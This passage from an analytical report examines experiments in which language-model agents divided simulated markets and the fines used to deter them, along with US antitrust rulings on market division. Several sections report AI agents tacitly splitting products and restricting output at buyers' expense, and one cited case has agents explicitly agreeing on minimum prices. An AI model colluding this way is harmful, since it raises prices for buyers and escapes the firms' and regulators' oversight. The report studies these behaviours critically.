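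Li's specialization index for a learner is

SI = 1 − H/log R,

where R is the number of regimes and H is the entropy, or spread, of the learner's affinities, which build up in the regimes where it wins. The index is 0 for an even spread and 1 if everything is in one regime. It averaged 0.75 when learners received a bonus for results in their favourite regime, 0.33 without the bonus and 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random. With four regimes, 0.33 corresponds to a learner with about 70% of its affinity in one regime, and 0.75 to one with about 93%. Competition alone did produce some specialization, as Li argues, but the bonus accounts for most of the distance from random. The index also describes one learner at a time, so eight learners that all favoured the same regime would each score 1.

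The specialists' predictions were 26.5% better on average than those of a population that used the single best method in every regime. This is a weak baseline, because a better generalist would switch methods when the regime changed. The learners in the study could have done this, since each kept separate beliefs for each regime. Li lists the lack of a comparison with such a generalist among the paper's limitations. The gain shows that using different methods in different conditions improves predictions, but one versatile learner might have been able to do that by itself.

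*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger generalist baselines. A language model plays a chief executive that can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model with different instructions. The chief executive writes the job descriptions, and training rewards every member equally for the organization's total result. In software projects, the share of opening plans that gave each agent its own component to build fell from 71% to 36% over training, while the share in which one agent builds and others test and review rose from 22% to 49%. Training also penalized organizations that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed, so the hiring itself isn't evidence that more agents helped.

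On a set of advanced mathematical proofs, the eight-hire organization scored 39.0% and a single agent scored 23.8%. But a single agent that had to write as much text as the whole organization scored 38.8%, and eight agents working separately, with the same model picking one of their answers, scored 34.8%. Across 14 benchmarks, the organization beat the separate agents by less than a point on average. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computer work, the organization scored 41.6%, below the single agent's 48.3%.

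Zarov and colleagues estimate that the organization reached similar scores in about a third of the time the long-working single agent needed, and in just over half the time the eight separate agents needed. A company that needs answers quickly may find that worth paying for. But because the separate agents couldn't talk to each other, the researchers can't tell how much of the time saved came from having different roles and how much from communication.

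### Comparing specialists with the best generalists

We can test whether specialization is efficient by comparing the specialized team with the best generalist team on the same task. Both teams need the same number of agents and the same computing budget, and the comparison should include time as well as output if speed matters. The generalists must also be free to coordinate, because in the one-pot kitchen, generalist cooks could match the specialists by taking turns but would lose to them if they ignored each other.

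Finding the best generalists is the hard part. If some generalist team does better, the specialists are inefficient by that measure, but if none does, the generalists may have learned badly, as the agents in the large kitchens did. Researchers can guard against this by training from many random starts, training first in a smaller version of the task, or writing a generalist strategy by hand. Predictions can help them choose which arrangements to try first. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports a model that uses measurable properties of the task to identify the best coordination strategy for 87% of held-out configurations.

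In a market, the result also depends on whose gains are counted. If only the agents' profits counted, the monopoly split of A and B would score highest.

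## Have AI agents divided markets, and did it do harm?

In simulated markets, pairs of language models have repeatedly divided products between themselves, even though they couldn't communicate with each other and nobody told them to collude. It is less clear whether this harmed buyers, because researchers have measured the division more carefully than the harm.

The evidence is also thin. In October 2026, Tran and Yu listed earlier evaluations of language-model agents in markets. They cited several on prices but only one on dividing a market, the experiment by Lin and colleagues that supplied the figures for products A and B. Lin and colleagues first posted it in September 2024 and revised it in May 2025. The two versions used different models, and buyers seem to have fared very differently in them.

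### Two copies of the same model

In the revised version, two copies of one language model each ran a firm for 50 rounds. Lin and colleagues tried six models: OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Every round, each agent chose how much of A and B to make. It could see prices, its own market shares and its own profits for up to 15 previous rounds, but not its rival's profits. Each agent also kept two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, and rewrote them every round.

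The researchers told each agent to maximize its long-run profit. They didn't say how many rounds there would be, so no agent could plan to take a short-term gain in the last one. The prompt also said that making very little of a product, or none, might be justified if that was profitable, especially when the product was costly to make. This makes it easier for an agent to leave a market. But the prompt advised agents to keep trying changes of 15 to 20 units even after settling on a strategy, which ought to make it easier to come back.

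Lin and colleagues judged the results by the HHI and by a consumer surplus ratio, which is what buyers gained divided by what they would have gained under Cournot competition. A ratio below 1 means buyers did worse than they would have against sellers who didn't coordinate.

### What one split cost

One pair of GPT-4.1 agents, with costs of 40 and 50, reached an HHI of 1.0 in both products and a consumer surplus ratio of about 0.726. Lin and colleagues call this "textbook collusion".

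If the agents sold equal amounts of the two products, the ratio corresponds to about 62.5 units of each at a price of 68.8, close to the monopoly outcome of 60 units at 70. Buyers got 976 of surplus per product per round instead of 1,344. The agents' profits rose by 353, almost as much as the 368 that buyers lost. Total welfare fell by only 16, or 0.6%, because moving all production to the lower-cost firm saved nearly as much as the lost sales would have been worth.

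So even the run that Lin and colleagues chose as their clearest case is clear only when judged by its effect on buyers, since its net effect on total welfare is close to zero.

To test whether the division was due to chance, the study resampled the 50 rounds in blocks of seven and found that both measures differed significantly from their Cournot levels. This rules out a brief fluctuation within the run as the explanation. It doesn't show how often another pair of agents would reach the same outcome, because all the rounds come from a single run of one market.

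Lin and colleagues plot the results for the six models without printing the numbers, but they report that many of the models divided markets effectively and that "a few" restricted production at buyers' expense. This summary deserves more attention than the representative run because it shows that harm to buyers was less common than market division.

### When specializing saves little or nothing

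With costs of 40 and 50, sellers who ignore each other's future reactions would specialize a little, each making 64% of the total output of the product it makes more cheaply. Specializing further saves money, so an HHI above the Cournot level could reflect either efficient specialization or harmful market allocation. Runs where the agents' costs were equal or nearly equal are more informative.

For each pair of costs, the table shows how much a complete split lowers production costs and how many units of each product the remaining seller must make before the split does any good.

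| Unit costs | Production cost saved | Total welfare rises above | Buyers gain above | Surplus ratio at the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 267 | 63.0 units | 73.3 units | 0.67 |
| 49 and 50 | 33 | 65.5 units | 67.3 units | 0.57 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 66.7 units | 66.7 units | 0.56 |

When costs are equal, the two thresholds are the same. The game also has no fixed costs, so a complete split with a surplus ratio below 1 is harmful whether we judge by buyers' welfare or total welfare.

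Lin and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times at each of three temperatures (settings for how random a model's choices are) in both the unequal-cost and equal-cost markets. They report that HHI and consumer surplus differed significantly from the Cournot levels. They also ran a pair of agents with costs of 49 and 50, and describe that run as textbook collusion too. If those two agents charged the monopoly price, buyers lost 483 per product per round, while the production saving was 33.

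Efficiency does not explain a trade like that. A cost gap of 1 gives the agents almost no reason to specialize, but they can use it to decide which product each should keep if they are going to split the market anyway. These runs are the best evidence in the experiment that agents divided a market and harmed buyers, but there are few of them, and nearly all come from one model. Lin and colleagues chart the surplus in these runs without giving figures, so the direction of the harm is better established than its size.

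### Why did nobody come back?

Lin and colleagues report that agents never re-entered a market after leaving it, although returning would have raised their short-term profit. They infer that the agents understood that re-entry would provoke retaliation. If so, the division would be collusion in Harrington's sense.

The inference is plausible, and the advice to keep experimenting somewhat strengthens it, because an agent that followed the advice in the abandoned market would have found that sales there were profitable. But if no agent re-entered, none retaliated either. The experiment contains no instance of the punishment that is supposed to sustain the division. An agent that had stopped looking at the other product would have produced the same record.

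The agents' own notes don't settle the question. Lin and colleagues quote a GPT-4.1 agent that they think was staying in one product to prevent retaliation. The agent did write that it should watch for "sudden retaliation/expansion in A", but it said it was cutting back on A because A had a thin margin while B was selling at 70. It hadn't left A, and it was considering raising its output of B to as much as 70 units, which would have lowered B's price. Another GPT-4.1 agent said it left B because total supply was keeping the price below cost, which is an ordinary reason to leave a market. But an agent could get stuck outside B if it wrote down that B loses money and kept believing its note after the rival had cut output and the price had recovered.

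In one of the quoted notes, however, a Claude agent that had given up product A observed that its rival was now making less of it, and wrote that this had created an opportunity to return at a profit. It added that "complete specialization may not be optimal long-term". A high price was attracting a competitor, as it should. Lin and colleagues themselves call this competitive behaviour, and it fits poorly with the claim that agents had an implicit understanding to stay away.

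Agents' notes are weak evidence in either direction. Tran and Yu forced agents to cut their prices and watched how rivals responded. Only one of the nine language models without special training for the game punished the cut, and most of the agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. Those were pricing games, and an agent may behave differently when a rival starts selling the same product. Still, mentions of retaliation predicted so little in those games that it would be odd to treat a passing one as proof of a threat in another setting.

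Agents' behavior is easier to interpret when they have a private channel. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers in which one agent offered in the first round to "coordinate who covers which niches". By the third round, the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

### Dividing a market and flooding it

A seller with a product to itself doesn't have to restrict output, and some of these agents evidently didn't.

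In another note quoted by Lin and colleagues, a Claude agent with unequal costs celebrates a "monopoly opportunity" in A. Its rival had stopped making A, and the price had jumped to 72.5. The agent was selling 55 units at that price, and buyers of A got a surplus of only 756, a little over half the Cournot level. But the agent also noted that its rival was making 85 units of B. At that quantity, the price of B can't have been above 57.5, so its buyers got a surplus of at least 1,806. Across both products, buyers' surplus was within 5% of what it would have been under Cournot competition.

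In the equal-cost market, a Claude agent wrote that it would watch whether its rival was attempting "coordination or market division". Lin and colleagues interpret this as the agent suspecting that its rival might be willing to split the market, and planning to test that. In the same note, the agent wrote that it would reconsider B if the price recovered above its cost of 50. The price was therefore at or below 50, which means the two firms were selling at least 100 units of B and buyers were getting more than twice the Cournot surplus. The agent was also considering producing 90 to 95 units of A, whereas a cartel would have produced 50.

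These are single moments, and the agents may have behaved differently later. The pattern was more consistent in the first version of the experiment, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used as the starting point for their own. They report that it paired GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents in a market with the same demand, the same costs of 40 and 50, and a cap of 100 units on each firm's output. In all ten runs reported for unequal costs, the firm with the lower cost for a product came to supply almost all of it. The agents often produced more than a monopolist would have, though, and frequently settled at around 80 units of one product and 5 of the other.

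If both firms did that, each product had 85 units on sale at a price of 57.5. Consumer surplus was 1,806, or 34% above the Cournot level, and total welfare was 3,244, or 16% above it. Each firm earned about 1,438 a round, slightly less than the 1,444 it would have earned under Cournot competition. The agents had divided the market, but it is hard to call the result a cartel when buyers were better off and neither firm earned more.

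The quantities of 80 and 5 are approximate, but output would have to be 12 units lower before buyers did worse than under Cournot competition.

In the same market, with the same costs, one division (HHI 1.0) reduced buyers' surplus by 27%, while another (HHI 0.89) increased it by 34%. One plausible explanation is that GPT-4.1 was better than the older models at finding the output that maximized its profit once it had a product to itself. If so, more capable agents may do more harm when they divide a market the same way, but two versions of one experiment are too little evidence to establish that.

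### Fining agents for specializing

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same market, with costs of 40 and 50, to study how to stop agents from dividing it. Three newer models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each played against a copy of themselves and against each of the other two, making six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

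The first condition had no rules. In the second, the prompt banned collusion, restricting output, and specializing in some products while leaving others to a competitor, but it set no penalty. In the third, the researchers published rules and enforced them. A program checked every round for high concentration, high specialization, firms that changed their output in step, and firms whose outputs stayed suspiciously similar. Penalties started with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200, and, as a last resort, suspension from the market. Both firms could see each other's status and read advice on how to return to good standing.

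The idea behind the fines is that a firm will stop colluding if

p × S ≥ the extra profit from colluding,

where p is the probability that the program catches it and S is the expected penalty. In this market, a firm earns 1,800 a round from the monopoly split and 1,444 under Cournot competition, so the extra profit is 356. The lowest fine takes 35% of 1,800, which is 630. Even that fine is enough if it follows in more than about 56% of rounds.

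| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in the top tier, "Severe" | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in the top two tiers | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| HHI above the Cournot level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialization above the Cournot level, more specialized firm | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The written ban made no reliable difference to the average tier, which fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. The enforced rules lowered the average tier for all six pairings. The p-value is 0.031, the lowest the test can produce with six pairings. The program enforcing the rules penalized or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in total.

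The experiment also tested different models together, whereas Lin and colleagues only paired models with copies of themselves. Agents built on different models divided the market about as much as identical ones did. Results from price experiments are mixed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) had four different models set prices against each other and found that mixing them did not by itself reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), coordination collapsed when a language model faced a simpler learning program, and the price increase shrank from 36% with three sellers to 3% with five. A market split that two agents can maintain may therefore not survive among five.

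### Did the fines help buyers?

The case for the enforced rules depends on what the tiers measure. Besides the HHI, they depend on how specialized each firm is. For a firm that makes a units of one product and b of the other, this measure, the coefficient of variation, comes to

CV = (a − b)/(a + b).

Under Cournot competition, each firm makes 46.7 units of one product and 26.7 of the other, which gives a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.27. A run counts as severe if either firm's CV is more than 150% above that, so one firm putting over 84% of its output into one product is enough.

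Because neither measure reflects the price, very different splits can land in the same tier, as two of those described above do.

| Outcome per product, costs 40 and 50 | Units | Price | Consumer surplus | Total welfare | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot competition | 73.3 | 63.3 | 1,344 | 2,789 | No evidence |
| GPT-4.1 run | 62.5 | 68.8 | 976 | 2,773 | Severe |
| Firms making 80 and 5 | 85 | 57.5 | 1,806 | 3,244 | Severe |

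Buyers gained 38% if the fines moved a pair of firms from the second row to the first, but lost 26% if the pair started in the third row. Both moves would appear in the results as the same success, a fall from the top tier to the bottom tier.

The rules have this problem too. A firm making 80 and 5 units gains nothing from the division, so there is no extra profit to deter, but its HHI of 0.89 is far above the maximum of 0.65 that the rules set for a return to good standing. At the lowest rate, it would pay a fine of about 503 a round for selling more than its competitive share at a lower price. If two firms in this market can each make at most 100 units, buyers and sellers together do best when each firm makes 100 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, which the rules also forbid. The remedy stated in the notices to firms was "Diversify across commodities".

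This also limits what we can conclude from the fall in the tiers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues fined firms for concentration and specialization, told them to diversify, and then measured the same two things. The result is good evidence that agents respond to fines and ignore a ban without them, but much weaker evidence that the agents stopped colluding. The researchers accept that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds like theirs, but the thresholds would give wrong results even if no firm tried to game them.

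Enforcing the rules almost certainly eliminated some efficient specialization. The average HHI corresponds to a leading seller with about 89% of a product's market without rules and about 76% with enforcement. If the leaders were the lower-cost firms, the rules shifted roughly an eighth of production to firms that paid 10 more per unit. The extra cost would be worthwhile if prices fell enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report neither prices nor consumer surplus for the three conditions. They do report profits, but their "profit excess" of 26.63 for firms without rules is easy to misread because it compares the two firms' combined profit over an entire run, 79,829, with the Cournot profit of a single round, 2,889.

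Whether those firms earned more than competing firms would have depends on how many rounds a run lasted, which the researchers don't state. They reproduce a notice from round 25, so a run had at least 25 rounds. If it had exactly 25, the firms earned 3,193 a round, 11% above the Cournot level, and probably overcharged buyers. If it had 28 or more, they earned less than the Cournot level, by 8% at 30 rounds and 45% at 50, the length that Lin and colleagues used. In that case, the firms had most likely been flooding the market, as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo seem to have done, yet half of them would still have scored as severe colluders.

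Profits were 16% lower under the enforced rules. That doesn't show whether prices changed either, because fines reduce profits even when buyers pay the same prices.

Repeating the experiment with equal costs would avoid these problems, because specialization would save nothing and the rules would have no efficiency to destroy. But the scoring would need to change first. With equal costs, each firm makes the same amount of both products under Cournot competition, so the benchmark CV is zero and a percentage increase over it is undefined. At costs of 49 and 50, the percentage is defined, but a firm would count as a severe colluder for putting only 54% of its output into one product.

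## How do US courts separate the two?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any contract, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They decide what is unreasonable in two ways. Under the per se rule, a court condemns a type of agreement without requiring proof of its effects. Under the rule of reason, it weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

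Rivals who agree to divide a market normally face the per se rule. They can escape it if their promise not to compete is an ancillary restraint, meaning one that serves a larger productive venture, such as a shared building or a new product. Lawyers call a restraint that serves no such venture naked. (All the cases below involved an agreement. Whether learning agents that drift apart have made one is a separate problem.)

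### Divisions with no venture behind them

In his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1972 *Topco* decision, Chief Justice Warren Burger described how the cast-iron pipe makers who lost *Addyston Pipe* in 1898 had divided their market. Their association covered more than three quarters of the country and controlled two thirds of the pipe made there. It reserved certain cities for particular members. In a reserved city, the chosen member sold at the association's price and paid the association a bonus, while the others submitted fake bids. Elsewhere, members held a secret auction for each customer, and the member that offered the association the largest bonus made the sale.

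An auction like that tends to give the job to the member with the lowest cost, because that member can afford the largest bonus. The cartel may therefore have made its pipe cheaply, like the cartels in Athey and Bagwell's model, but its customers still paid the association's price.

The pipe makers argued that their prices were reasonable. Judge William Howard Taft held that their power to set prices was enough to make the agreement illegal. *The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine After Dagher* (Werden, 2007) quotes the test Taft took from older common law. Courts should enforce a promise not to compete only if it is secondary to a lawful bargain and one side needs the promise to secure what the bargain legitimately gives that side. The pipe makers' agreement failed this test because it was not secondary to any lawful bargain.

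The division in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia, Inc.* (1990) looked more like ordinary business. BRG and HBJ sold bar exam preparation courses to law graduates and had competed in Georgia. In 1980 HBJ agreed to license its trade name to BRG and stay out of Georgia, and BRG agreed to stay out of the rest of the country. BRG would pay HBJ $100 per student plus 40% of revenue over $350. BRG immediately raised the price of its course from $150 to $400.

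If the 40% applied student by student, HBJ collected $120 for each student that BRG taught, and BRG kept $280, almost twice the old price. The payments also gave HBJ a reason to stay out of Georgia, because it would have lost $120 for each student it won back from BRG. The Court held the agreement unlawful on its face. Even if one calls the trade-name licence a venture, it is hard to see how BRG's promise to stay out of the other 49 states helped anyone sell a course in Georgia. HBJ's promise to stay out of Georgia, by contrast, might have encouraged BRG to invest in the name.

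If we count only buyers' gains, a flat ban on such promises would never be wrong in the earlier market for product A. If the rival could sell profitably at the lone seller's price of 70, its promise to stay out makes buyers worse off. If it couldn't, it would stay out without promising anything. The ban would also prohibit the split that raised total welfare when the rival's cost was 60, but that split hurt buyers too.

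### When a promise not to compete creates something

The arithmetic changes if A doesn't exist yet. Both agents could make it for 50 a unit, but one of them would first have to develop it, at a cost equivalent to 800 a round, and the other could copy it for free. If both sold A, each would earn 556 a round before development costs. The developer would lose 244 a round, so it wouldn't develop A.

| Arrangement | Developer's profit | Rival's profit | Consumer surplus |
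|---|---|---|---|
| Rival may copy for free, so nobody develops A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival promises to stay out | 450 | 0 | 625 |
| Rival may sell A if it pays half the development cost | 156 | 156 | 1,111 |

The same promise to stay out cost buyers 486 when A already existed, but here it leaves them 625 better off. They would do better still if the rival paid its share and competed.

In *Polk Bros., Inc. v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc.* (1985), Judge Easterbrook faced this problem with two retailers that shared a new building in Burbank, Illinois. Polk sold appliances and home furnishings, and Forest City sold building materials and tools. Forest City promised not to sell furniture or major appliances there, and Polk promised not to sell lumber, paint, hardware and many other goods. In 1978 they extended the promises for 50 years. Forest City's new managers later wanted to sell appliances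 and argued that the promise was an illegal division of products. The trial judge agreed.

The appeals court disagreed with the trial judge. Polk spent heavily on advertising and on staff who demonstrated its goods. A neighbour could have kept its televisions in boxes, waited for Polk to persuade the customer, and then offered a lower price. Polk wouldn't have joined the project without protection from such free riding. The trial judge had reasoned that a promise this essential couldn't be ancillary. Easterbrook rejected that reasoning because it put the dictionary meaning of the word ahead of the purpose of the law. The court instead considered whether the promise might help a venture that could increase output.

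He also judged the promise as of the day the parties made it. He called the period after construction, when all that remained of the bargain was two neighbours not competing, "the wrong focus". If courts released firms from these promises as soon as the building was finished, fewer firms would build.

That put the agreement under the rule of reason, where Easterbrook first asked about market power. Forest City offered no evidence of any. The agreement covered two stores on one site, and their customers came by car and could easily drive elsewhere.

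Polk had promised not to sell Toro products, but it cheated. Between 1979 and 1984 it sold about $2.2 million of Toro mowers, snowblowers and other garden equipment, keeping some of it in a back room. Cartel members cheat on each other too. Secret sales and complaints about them show that a restraint stops a firm from making sales it wants to make, but they don't show that the restraint harms buyers.

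In *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines* (1986), a federal appeals court in Washington extended this reasoning to a network. Atlas organized long-distance moves through independent local movers. After deregulation, these movers could also take long-distance jobs for themselves while benefiting from Atlas's name and services. Atlas said it would drop any mover that did so, unless the mover put its own business into a separate company with a different name. Judge Robert Bork upheld the policy because it prevented free riding and because Atlas, with about 6% of the market, had too little power to raise prices by restricting output.

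### The grocers' territories

*Topco* is harder to defend. Topco was a cooperative of about 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains in 33 states. It bought more than 1,000 products for them, mostly under brand names it owned, so they could match the private labels of the national chains. Each member had a territory in which, in practice, no other member could sell Topco brands, and some members held territories where they had no stores. New members needed votes from 75% of existing members, or 85% if a member within 100 miles objected.

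The trial judge found that the territories increased competition overall, because they helped members compete with bigger chains. The Supreme Court reversed without deciding whether he was right, because it held that agreements between competitors to allocate territories were unlawful per se, regardless of their benefits.

The market figures support the critics. An average member had about 6% of its local market, and Topco brands made up about 10% of what members sold, so the restraint limited competition over about 0.6% of grocery sales in a typical territory. Burger pointed out that Topco products hadn't existed before the cooperative, so the members weren't taking away competition that shoppers already had. He would have treated the territories as ancillary. Justice Harry Blackmun predicted that the ruling would make it easier for "the bigs" to get bigger, and voted with the majority only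 because he thought the per se rule was too well established to resist.

The majority replied that "courts are of limited utility in examining difficult economic problems" and could not meaningfully weigh competition lost in Topco products against competition gained with the national chains. It did not trust private firms to make that choice either, because they had a stake in it, and said the decision belonged to Congress. It added that a fixed rule would let businesses know in advance what was illegal.

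A court that tries to weigh an agreement's benefits has to rely heavily on the parties, who have a strong incentive to argue whatever helps them. Topco argued that the cooperative couldn't survive without exclusive territories, but also that no member had ever failed to build a new store for lack of a licence. The majority found it difficult to see how both could be true.

After the ruling, the *Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (September 1972) banned territorial limits on sales. But it let Topco give members areas of "prime responsibility", choose which store locations to license, drop members that promoted the brand poorly, and require a member entering another's area to pay reasonable compensation for the goodwill it found there. That last option resembles the bottom row of the table above, since the newcomer pays for what it would otherwise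 get free and buyers keep the competition. Topco is still in business, so it evidently could exist without fully exclusive territories, though the milder arrangements may have had some of the same effect.

In *Rothery*, Bork wrote that later decisions had effectively overruled *Topco* insofar as it made all restraints between competitors unlawful per se. But four years later, in *Palmer*, the Supreme Court cited *Topco* as good law, and lower courts still have to follow it. Judge Kayatta (2024) notes in *United States v. American Airlines Group Inc* that a leading treatise argues the Court should have found the territories in *Topco* ancillary.

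### Four questions to ask about a division

The cases give four questions to ask when rivals have agreed on a split. Some of the answers below are inferences from the facts, particularly those on *Palmer* and on whether Topco's territories were too broad.

| Case | Is there a joint productive venture? | Does the restraint help it work? | Is it broader than needed? | Did the parties compete before? | Result |
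|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Addyston Pipe* | No | No | No legitimate need | Yes | Unlawful |
| *Palmer* | At most, a licence | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, in Georgia | Unlawful on its face |
| *Topco* | Yes, shared brands | Trial judge thought so | Probably | No | Unlawful per se |
| *Polk Bros.* | Yes, a shared building | Yes | Hardly tested | Not on that site | Per se rule did not apply |
| *Rothery* | Yes, a national network | Yes | Apparently not | To some extent | Lawful |

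A "no" to the last question is not a defence. In *Palmer*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it makes no difference whether the parties split a market where both do business or reserve a different market for each. If the owners of two agents agreed from the start that one would sell only A and the other only B, they couldn't defend the agreement by saying the agents had never competed. Earlier competition is still useful evidence because it can supply a price for comparison, such as the $150 in Georgia.

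How much a defendant has to show before it escapes the per se rule is less settled. In 2023 Easterbrook wrote another opinion on ancillary restraints, in a case about McDonald's restaurants that had agreed not to hire each other's workers. Steptoe's *Seventh Circuit No Poach Agreements May Be Per Se Illegal* describes it as the first appellate opinion to conclude that such agreements can be per se violations, if they are not validly ancillary. Sweat, in *Deslandes v. McDonald's*, argues that the decision directly contradicts *Polk Bros.*

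Easterbrook's rule about timing would be awkward to apply to learning agents. Polk and Forest City negotiated their promises before they built anything, so a court could ask what the promises were for. When agents gradually withdraw from each other's products, there is no comparable date of agreement. Their owners might have built something together, such as a shared delivery system, but a division of products that appeared months later may have had nothing to do with building it.

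### The Northeast Alliance

American Airlines and JetBlue, two of the largest carriers in New York and Boston, announced the Northeast Alliance in July 2020. American was underusing slots (permissions to take off or land at a particular time) at New York's JFK airport. JetBlue wanted to grow in New York but couldn't get enough slots. The airlines argued that by pooling slots and gates and planning a single schedule, they could use both fleets better and offer more flights, shorter connections and a stronger alternative to Delta. In this report's terms, they proposed to specialize by route.

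They had previously competed on 29 nonstop routes to and from the two cities. Under the alliance they decided together which of them would fly a route, when, and with which aircraft. They also pooled revenue. Each year, each carrier would first receive a base amount that reflected its recent performance, and the two would then divide any additional revenue in proportion to the capacity each supplied. The aim was "metal neutrality", meaning that neither airline would care whose plane a passenger chose, because taking a passenger from the partner, unlike taking one from Delta, added nothing to the pool.

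On its own, dividing the extra revenue according to capacity would reward a carrier for adding seats. But the carriers were also coordinating capacity, so that incentive protects passengers less.

The Department of Justice and several states sued in 2021. After a month-long trial with two dozen witnesses and more than a thousand exhibits, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the airlines in May 2023. The First Circuit affirmed in November 2024, in an opinion by Judge Kayatta. JetBlue had left the alliance by then, but American pursued the appeal because it wanted to be free to make a similar deal.

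Sorokin applied the rule of reason rather than the per se rule, although he thought that assigning routes closely resembled illegal market allocation. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the restraint substantially harms competition. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a benefit to competition. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the benefit, or that the harm outweighs it.

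At the first step, Sorokin found that the alliance had assigned at least 13 markets that both carriers had served to one or the other. American, for example, had stopped flying between Boston and LaGuardia. On routes that both kept, they no longer competed with "wingtip" flights, which leave at about the same time. He concluded that travellers had less capacity, fewer flights or less choice on multiple routes, including busy ones, and that the airlines would probably divide more routes between them.

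The airlines then had to show what passengers got in return.

| Claimed gain | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Fuller use of American's slots | American had intended to lease slots to JetBlue anyway, and nothing showed that its other improvements needed the alliance |
| More flights and routes in New York and Boston | The growth took aircraft from elsewhere, some would have happened anyway, and air travel was recovering from the pandemic |
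| Stronger competition with Delta | Delta's response was "milquetoast, at best", and helping two firms against a third doesn't by itself help passengers |
| Better schedules | The airlines had given up competing on departures at the same time of day |
| More flexible loyalty benefits | Small, and available through a looser alliance |

The best argument for the alliance was that it would put unused slots to use, but a lease would have done that while leaving the two airlines free to compete. Similarly, the cheaper seller of A could take over production without any promise from its rival.

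American's claim that the alliance added flights failed mostly for lack of evidence. American said the alliance had brought nearly 50 new nonstop routes and more frequent flights on over 130 others, but it relied on the airlines' own slides. Sorokin found no support for the claim that either fleet had grown because of the alliance, so more flights in New York had to be weighed against fewer flights elsewhere.

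For the loyalty benefits, Sorokin could point to American's existing West Coast alliance with Alaska Airlines as an alternative. It let passengers book across both airlines and included limited revenue sharing, but the two didn't coordinate schedules or divide overlapping routes. The comparison is imperfect because American and Alaska had hardly competed directly, but it shows that airlines can share loyalty benefits without agreeing on who flies where.

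The airlines also couldn't defend the route division as an ancillary restraint, because Sorokin found that it was at the core of the alliance. Easterbrook rejected similar-sounding reasoning in *Polk Bros.*, where the trial judge had thought the promise too important to be ancillary. But that promise helped to get a building built in Burbank, whereas the airlines created no new product, and their alliance consisted mostly of the coordination they wanted to justify.

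Kayatta said that at the second step the airlines had to show benefits to consumers and to "the competitive process", not to themselves. A US court would therefore give sellers no credit for the 289 they gained from the split at costs of 40 and 60.

### Did it matter whether total output fell?

On appeal, American mainly objected that the judge had treated the alliance's actual effects on output and price as immaterial. It argued that the government had to prove with data that output had fallen or that prices had risen above a competitive level. American said capacity had increased.

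Kayatta answered that the judge had found reduced output, and that American hadn't shown this finding to be clearly wrong. The finding concerned particular routes rather than the airlines' total output. Looking at routes is reasonable, because someone who needs to get from Boston to New York gains little from an extra flight to Florida.

Even on a single route, though, one airline's exit doesn't prove that the number of seats fell. A lone seller of A might offer 60 units or 100. American argued that seats had increased on two busy routes that one partner had left, from Boston to LaGuardia and from Boston to Washington's Reagan airport. But it made this argument only in its final written reply and relied on an exhibit that wasn't in the trial record, so the appeals court refused to consider it. As a result, no court weighed the evidence that came closest to showing whether dividing a route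 had reduced output there.

The evidence on fares was thin as well. One government expert testified that the pandemic recovery made it hard to tell whether the alliance had harmed consumers. Another used a model, which the judge accepted only as a sign of upward pressure on prices. The decision gives strong evidence of what the airlines stopped doing and how little they could prove in their defence, but it doesn't measure how much passengers lost.

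American also wanted credit for the flights added at the alliance's airports but objected when the judge considered flights lost elsewhere. A full count of the alliance's effect on output would have to include both.

American petitioned the Supreme Court to hear the case on 27 February 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. The Court declined on 30 June 2025. The First Circuit's judgment stands, but a refusal to hear a case isn't a ruling on the argument, so the Supreme Court hasn't decided how far output across a whole market can excuse dividing particular routes.

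The doubts in *Topco* about judges' ability to analyze economic problems look partly right. Sorokin examined a complicated alliance in detail, but it took a month-long trial, and he entirely rejected the opinions of three of the airlines' four experts. He didn't have to make a close call between harms and benefits, because the airlines proved almost no benefits.

### Guidance after the 2000 guidelines

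Kayatta cited the 2000 collaboration guidelines from the FTC and the Department of Justice to support his account of which benefits count. Under those guidelines, a saving didn't count if it came from an anticompetitive cut in output or if the firms could achieve it by practical and significantly less restrictive means. The agencies withdrew the guidelines the following month, in December 2024. They said the guidelines no longer offered reliable guidance for modern markets, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The withdrawal didn't change the case law, but firms lost an official explanation of how the agencies would apply it.

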